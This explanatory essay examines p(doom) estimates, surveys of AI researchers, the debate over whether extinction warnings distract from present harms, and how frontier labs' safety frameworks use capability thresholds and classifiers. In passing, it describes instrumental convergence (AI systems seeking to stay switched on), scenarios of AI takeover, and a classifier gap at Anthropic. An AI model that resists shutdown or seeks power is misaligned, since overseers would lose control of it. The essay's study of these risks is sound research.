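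AI Impacts' own surveys also show that wording can greatly change the answers. In 2023 it asked some respondents when machines would be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about all occupations. These are nearly the same event, yet the forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, Zhang and colleagues asked a question much like AI Impacts' long-run one and got a median of 2 percent for an extremely bad outcome, compared with AI Impacts' 5 percent.

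AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is for literal extinction, because the question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and AI Impacts suspects that the share for extinction is low. Headlines about AI "wiping out humanity" may therefore describe an outcome that many respondents consider much less likely than 5 percent.

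Scientific American also reported suspicions about AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from funders connected with effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. AI Impacts adds that funding for such surveys is easy to get, so it has little reason to please any funder, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing bias while trying to introduce it. There is no sign that funders affected the results. They probably do affect which surveys exist, because a group needs funding to ask 2,778 people about extinction.

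### Whether AI researchers can forecast this at all

Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting their effects on the world. *Thousands of AI Authors* acknowledges this and warns against treating its respondents' answers as a reliable guide to the truth. The respondents disagreed so widely that most of them must be far off on many questions. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, but AI has since advanced in mathematics far faster than that.

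AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking anyway. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a survey can show whether that's true even if the respondents are bad forecasters. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and a guess from thousands of well-informed people is often better than an unstated one from whoever is in charge. Dietterich doesn't think most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit.

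Both sides have a point, since the same answers can be good evidence about researchers' opinions and poor evidence about the risk. The claim that many AI researchers think AI could go terribly wrong is well supported, but the claim that there is a 5 percent chance of extinction is not. The airplane comparison works only if listeners treat the opinions as an engineering estimate.

### Two percent or 1 in 30 million

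The most extreme evidence that such answers are unstable comes from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million after they saw a list of rare events.

Besides the list, the researchers also changed the answer format from a percentage to "1 in X", and either change could lower the estimates. A blank followed by a percent sign encourages people to write whole numbers from 0 to 100, while "1 in" encourages them to write numbers in the thousands or millions. Testing each change separately would show which mattered more.

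AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers react in the same way. If they did, their median of 5 percent could mean almost anything. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to write a whole number would pick 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10, 20 or 50 percent, and it would be strange if all of those answers stood for tiny numbers. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody has repeated the experiment.

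It also argues that people who think about AI risk for a long time should come across other rare events to compare it with and lower their estimates, whereas respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This argument is less convincing than the one about whole numbers, because people who already consider the danger serious have more reason to think about it. Still, nobody will know how the answer format affects AI researchers' estimates until someone asks a random half of them to answer in the form "1 in X".

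### Surveys with other questions

In 2025, researchers at University College London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and only 3 percent named existential risk (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The team complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the field's wide range of views (Tech Brew, 2025).

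AI Impacts criticised this survey in turn. The response rate was 4 percent, the organisers don't appear to have reported any attempt to measure bias in who responded, and they seem to have excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. But the two results don't conflict, so there is no need to reject this one. A homeowner asked for her biggest worry about her house will probably mention the roof or the mortgage, even if she thinks a fire is quite possible and pays for insurance.

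AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities. In 2023, 86 percent thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the 11 scenarios they rated. The UCL result is good evidence that extinction isn't what most AI researchers worry about most, but weak evidence for the answer in the subtitle of UCL's article, "Our survey suggests not", because people can be concerned about something without ranking it first.

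Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety. Although 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who aren't worried don't read them.

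People who work on the risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. People who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to choose this career, so the median describes the field's leaders and not AI researchers in general.

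One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, which fits AI Impacts' suspicion about its own respondents. The attendees slightly favoured spending less on the danger of AI systems seizing power, and strongly favoured spending more on the danger of people using AI to seize it. A high estimate of the chance of catastrophe didn't translate directly into wanting more work on its best-known cause, even in a group whose median was 25 percent.

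Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a November 2026 policy survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35 percent wanted slower progress, while 39 percent wanted faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted over three such eventful years, but the results aren't directly comparable, because AI Impacts asked which rate of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future and didn't offer stopping as an option. Researchers can also favour a slowdown because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks, even if they think extinction is very unlikely.

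All these results could come from the same group of people. For example, 25 of a hundred researchers might put the risk of extinction at zero, 35 at 5 percent and 40 at 10 percent or more, which makes the median 5 percent. If each named one main worry, perhaps three would say extinction and the rest would say misinformation, surveillance or unemployment. If the five most worried went to a meeting on existential risk, the median there might be 25 percent. More than half of the hundred might also say, for different reasons, that AI should slow down.

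### Did the numbers make worry more acceptable?

A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would find it silly. Learning from a survey that half of them share the worry could lead her to speak up. If enough researchers reacted this way, the survey would change the field's norms as well as measure its opinions. AI Impacts notes that the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

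The share of survey respondents who thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Nearly all of the increase came before the "half of AI researchers" claim existed. The claim became famous in the spring of 2023, and the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is small enough to be chance.

The estimates of risk didn't rise after the claim spread either. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, so there is no sign that researchers were copying the famous number. AI Impacts also asked how far people's concerns about AI risk come from misunderstanding AI research. In 2022, 59 percent of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and 55 percent still did in 2023, after the claim had spread.

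The 2016 result could still have contributed to the rise by 2022, but so could six years of rapid progress in AI and the growth of safety research as a career. Different people also answered each time, so a panel that questions the same people repeatedly would help. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one on AI since 2025, though its early rounds were mostly about AI's future capabilities and economic effects.

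These surveys also measure private opinions, but a norm depends on what people think their colleagues believe. AI Impacts came close to asking about this in 2023, when it asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines will outperform people at everything. 44 percent said "not much". A similar question about extinction would be needed to show whether researchers underestimate how worried their colleagues are. Surveyors could then tell a random half of the respondents the true figures and test whether this makes them more willing to speak up or to work on safety.

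In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The most direct testimony about the effect of visible colleagues comes from John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, who said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that such coordination might become necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. A researcher can learn from an anonymous survey that many of her colleagues are worried, but not which ones, or whether they would support her if she spoke up.

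## The warnings of 2023 and the dispute over distraction

In the spring of 2023, some of the best-known people in AI warned under their own names that the technology might wipe out humanity, and interviewers began asking them for their p(doom).

### From forum comment to interview question

The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have coined "p(doom)" in 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, a forum that hosted many of the early arguments about AI risk. In 2010 he used it mockingly, suggesting that anyone interested in p(DOOM) should be wary of consulting an organisation that wants money to save the world. Other users voted the comment down. A few AI safety researchers were using the term by late 2021, but it became widely known only after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

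Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced AI systems. On 29 March Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in Time magazine for shutting down AI development. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

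In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gave a personal estimate of around 20 percent for the chance of catastrophe. His inputs included a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50 percent chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. The product of these two is more than 25 percent, so something else must have lowered his estimate.

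Hinton's own impression is that the risk is above 50 percent, but he says 10 to 20 percent after allowing for the views of people who disagree with him. Both figures are reasonable to report, but a journalist who averages estimates that already allow for other people's views counts the same opinions several times.

By the end of 2023, stating one's p(doom) was a custom in the field. Liron Shapira made the question a regular segment of his online show, Doom Debates. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes a safety researcher who refused to give an interviewer a figure because "the social norm of asking for off-the-cuff numbers" makes them seem more important than they are. Yudkowsky also dislikes the custom, although his own estimate is above 95 percent. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

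Stating a number also signals which group the speaker belongs to. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, calls the term a shibboleth of people worried about existential risk and an easy target for everyone else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly think that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. These claims fit what people in the field report, but they rest on observation rather than measurement. One could test them by asking the same researchers for a figure anonymously and again in front of colleagues.

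### A warning without a number

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the year's most prominent warning, a single sentence that gave no probability. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and business leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) judges it the most successful attempt so far to get public and media attention for AI risk.

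Leaving out a number probably helped the statement attract signatures. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that their own p(doom) is above zero, so they could hardly have signed a sentence containing Bengio's 20 percent. But a signature doesn't show whether the signer thinks the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent, or what they would give up to reduce it.

In a July 2023 poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 70 percent of 1,001 US voters also endorsed the same sentence. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024, only about 40 percent did.

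### Doom by when, and given what?

Two people who both say "30 percent" may be answering different questions. King lists several things that p(doom) can mean:

- the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years
- the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years
- the chance that we die soon after someone builds AGI, assuming someone does
- the same chance, assuming someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people

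Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone soon after it arrives. She puts the chance of its arriving within ten years at 20 percent, and within a century at 80 percent. She could truthfully give an interviewer any of three figures for her p(doom): 50 percent if superintelligence arrives, about 10 percent for the next decade (0.5 × 0.2), or about 40 percent for the century (0.5 × 0.8).

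The term "doom" is just as imprecise. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, estimated about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Press reports led with that figure, although he put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20 percent.

It's also unclear what the forecaster assumes people will do about the danger. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on these probabilities compared AI with an asteroid. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a deadly impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and a government needs that figure to decide whether to pay for a defence. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them, so a p(doom) "if we do nothing" describes a situation that nobody expects.

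King advises dropping the term and naming the event. That would fix the ambiguity, since a question can specify an outcome, a date and conditions, as some survey questions do, but it wouldn't give anyone better grounds for the answer.

### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no such grounds exist. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using it. But they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent doesn't do this unless the forecaster can explain it. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden some people and companies much more than others.

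A forecaster might explain an estimate by pointing to a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

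A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control it.

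That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. A quarter of its AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The forecasters' written reasons contained the sort of speculation anyone might offer.

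Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is not a good reason to trust an unexplained forecast of a very rare event. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that he never goes below 1 percent, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two disagree on only 1 event in 100, and then by less than a percentage point. This difference is so small that under the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead. Under the Brier score, another standard method, it would take around a trillion.

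The situation isn't quite that hopeless, because everyday events make up 99 percent of this imaginary test. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of a thousand unrelated rare events, about ten should happen. If none does, the estimates were almost certainly too high. But a good record of forecasting rare floods and coups might not carry over to AI, so the lack of a reference class matters more here than the arithmetic of scoring.

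Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear for the world are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen, so an unsure forecaster does well to lean upwards. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think whoever wants to restrict others has to prove the case. That rule is fair in a debate about liberty, but less useful for judging how big the danger is.

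### Why give a number anyway?

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts, but in words. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. She worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, so she had a professional interest in the answer, but her point is a good one. A government that lets companies keep developing AI is treating the risk as acceptable, whether or not it states a figure, and that judgement is harder to question without one.

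People also interpret expressions of likelihood differently. Hickman cites a test in which the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common ones, and their answers varied widely. Two officials may agree that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" when one means a chance of one in a hundred and the other means one in a million.

In her main example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10 percent. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1 percent chance and, if it happened, would raise the estimate of AI risk to one in a thousand. The second gives it an 80 percent chance and would move only from 10 to 10.2 percent. The two therefore disagree about the next few years as well as about the end of the world, and what happens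 in those years will settle part of the argument.

The first person's numbers contradict each other. If an attack has a 1 percent chance and would leave the risk at one in a thousand, the risk must already be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her stated estimate. This mistake supports both sides, because it shows that a professional forecaster can easily give inconsistent probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but also that readers can catch the inconsistency only because she used numbers.

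Hickman also defends forecasts of events without a clear precedent. In December 2021 Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34 percent. Their estimate rose to 45 percent by late January and 70 percent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is impressive, but one success can't show that a method works. It's also a weak answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from many past invasions and troop build-ups.

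Shapira's defence of the question is more modest. He thinks a p(doom) conveys only about one bit of information, which is whether the speaker is between 10 and 90 percent or confident one way or the other. But that bit can explain a lot. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated AI regulation with the policy analyst Dean Ball, Shapira found their disagreement much clearer after Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90 percent and Ball put his below 0.1 percent. Neither man could justify his figure to a decimal place, but the disagreement was clear without that precision.

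The two sides disagree less about policy than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and supporters of p(doom) estimates mostly want those too. They disagree about measures with serious downsides, such as stopping the development of more powerful models, which make sense only if the risk is large. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such measures. One reader of their essay objected that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also work if it turns out to be high. Applying that test requires some idea of how high the risk could plausibly be.

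### The claim that doom distracts

A separate complaint is that talk of extinction does harm even when no one acts on it, because it distracts from damage AI is already doing. Attention, money and legislative time are limited, so spending them on a hypothetical superintelligence leaves less for dealing with biased hiring software, fake images, surveillance and lost jobs.

The journal Nature put this most bluntly in a June 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, which concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", unlike serious discussion of actual risks. The editors also thought such stories encourage countries to race for AI and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias, considers the warnings a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI.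 Writing in Scientific American, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender wanted policy to rest on relevant research, and complained that too much of the research comes from company laboratories or industry-funded academics. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones redirects resources and lawmakers' attention.

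The worry about distraction predates the 2023 warnings. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, thought that stories about superintelligence might crowd out pressing issues. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out immediate challenges, which is some evidence against the theory that talk of doom serves technology companies. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wanted policymakers to concentrate on nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

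*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) broke the distraction claim into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present AI. For each step, the paper asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

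Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They add that executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about a system that seeks power.

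Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the group isn't neutral. Its examples are also selective, and one governor's decisions can't show what legislators would have done without the warnings. But the group is right that critics had mostly asserted that the warnings were a distraction without looking for evidence.

### Three experiments on the public

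The best direct test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments and recruited 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three of the groups read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

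Participants then rated various outcomes on three measures. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance that it would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. If existential warnings distract people from immediate harms, participants who read the existential headlines should rate those harms lower than participants who read nothing.

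The headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. Going from 1 to 5 is a distance of four points, so the February effect is about 7 percent of the scale. The same headlines had these effects on ratings of immediate harms:

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
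|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| May | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| June | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all were false, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

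Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the first is statistically significant. The drop of 0.42 in May just misses significance and is the only result that would support the distraction claim. The drop disappeared in the June experiment, which was meant partly to replicate the earlier ones. This is good evidence that reading about doom doesn't make people dismiss present harms.

The university's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, slightly overstates the data. In June, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact. The likelihood question also covered only ten years, so someone who fears extinction in 2060 would have to rate its likelihood as low.

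The experiments have two larger limits. First, participants rated each harm separately, so they could give 9 out of 10 to both extinction and bias, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose between them. The first two experiments also asked people to rank the risks, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Second, the experiments compared kinds of headline, not headlines with and without a probability, so they can't show whether a figure such as "10 percent" has any effect beyond that of the warning around it.

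After the study appeared, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong to believe the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, after watching policy debates in which AI ethics and AI safety campaigners benefited from each other's efforts, though they rarely wanted to work together.

### Money and attention after the warnings

If the warnings diverted resources, there should be traces in grants, searches and laws. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald, who looked for such traces in late 2023.

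Grants to critics of AI's present harms went up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

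Searches and social media show a similar pattern. Prominent critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers faster from the spring of 2023 onward than before. Grunewald also modelled Google searches, controlling for general interest in AI. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Most other topics showed no clear effect. The model assumes that no hidden factor affects several of these searches at once, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic.

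In policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit the following month is the best example of existential risk drawing attention away from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That may be true, but a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, so those on existential risk left less time for other subjects.

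Rising budgets for work on present harms don't rule out that the warnings diverted money from it, because everything to do with AI was growing. Suppose a foundation raises its spending on present harms from $10 million to $20 million and its spending on extinction risk from $10 million to $60 million. Spending on present harms doubles, but its share falls from a half to a quarter. Whether the warnings diverted money from present harms depends on what the foundation would otherwise have done with the extra $50 million. Grunewald's data also stop about half a year after the statement, and foundations can take longer than that to change what they fund.

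### Does the message work at all?

Warnings about extinction can distract the public only if people pay attention to them. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

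Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Participants therefore saw each message about three times. Unlike the Zurich ratings, this method required them to choose between messages.

Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Most of the researchers work for organisations that want stronger action on AI risk, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them, so the result goes against their own experience. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their lives.

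The scores are only relative, so the extinction messages may have persuaded some people despite ranking last. Each theme also had just three messages, so a single badly worded one could greatly lower the average, as happened with mental health. The test took place almost a year before Hubinger's estimate made headlines, and opinions may have changed since. Still, it's hard to see how extinction messages could have distracted people from jobs and children when they were less persuasive than messages about those topics in a direct comparison.

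The researchers also found very few searches for "AI extinction" after the statement and the pause letter, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until reports of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. The researchers conclude that campaigners worried about catastrophe should build support for regulation by talking about present harms. If that works, attention to present harms would help efforts to prevent extinction, not compete with them as the distraction claim implies.

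A longer and more personal warning can have more effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in matching surveys before and after.

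People chose from seven ranges, and the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by only one range, from a midpoint of 50 percent to a midpoint of 70 percent. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The event mostly changed the estimates of newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

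The participants had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and they were asked to assume that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. The study had no comparison group. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and some participants may have given the answer he seemed to want. The study also had no questions about bias, misinformation or jobs, so it shows that a warning can raise concern about extinction but not whether it reduces concern about other issues.

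### Researchers, editors and grant-makers

None of these studies sampled the people whose attention the critics were most worried about. The Zurich and message-testing participants were members of the public. Of the 89 participants at Harvard, 13 were students and eight were faculty or academic researchers, while most of the rest worked outside academia or had retired. A member of the public can worry about two things at once, but a funder with a fixed budget, a conference with a fixed number of slots or a doctoral student choosing one thesis topic has to give something up.

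*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. Surveys of researchers help only a little with these questions. In University College London's 2025 survey, just 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry, but researchers' worries may differ from what they can get funded.

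An experiment could test whether warnings about existential risk distract researchers from other problems. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field studied how AI experts react to different safety arguments by randomly assigning them one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention existential risk. To test distraction, researchers could use the same design and then ask the experts to divide a fixed research budget between bias, misinformation and loss of control. They would need more people than Field's 111, since four groups of about 28 would reveal only a large effect. They could also have journal editors read one of the texts and then judge invented submissions.

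There are too few grant-makers for such an experiment, but many of them publish what they fund. Researchers could compare funders that took up extinction risk after 2023 with similar ones that didn't, to see whether the first group cut the share it spends on present harms.

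## Risk probabilities in lab safety policies, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their heads all signed the May 2023 statement warning of extinction risk from AI. Within a year, each company had published a safety framework, a policy setting out the tests and safeguards that apply as its models become more capable. None of the three frameworks set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

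### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) described a catastrophe by its size, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlighted the company's commitment to pause training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever their abilities advanced faster than its safety procedures.

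OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a framework that graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several areas. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would keep developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 listed "critical capability levels", abilities that could make a model seriously dangerous without extra protection.

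All three companies relied on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger promised safeguards. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

Anthropic first gives its models quick tests of biological knowledge. In a post explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of them. It can therefore no longer argue that the risk is low, but it can't conclude that the risk is high either, because knowing biology isn't enough to build a weapon. In a slower test of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as the plans of people with only the internet, but Anthropic still couldn't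 tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. It has also supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

Anthropic turned on the next level of safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. The most important are classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic had also planned to vet customers who need exemptions, respond quickly to newly discovered ways around the safeguards, require several people's approval for access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and plant fake weights to catch intruders.

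A threshold can trigger sensible safeguards that don't work as intended. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

### Why the labs chose abilities

A lab can test whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, but it can't test whether the model's chance of ending civilisation is 1 percent or 0.001 percent. Even predicting a model's abilities turned out to be hard. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests with a safety margin, so that a result would still hold after a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company admitted that its methods couldn't support confident predictions about that margin.

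Capability thresholds also let people with very different p(doom)s agree on what to do. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can both want strict safeguards on a model that helps people make bioweapons. Anthropic hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act. Companies probably also favor thresholds because they don't want to publish the chance of killing everyone that they consider acceptable.

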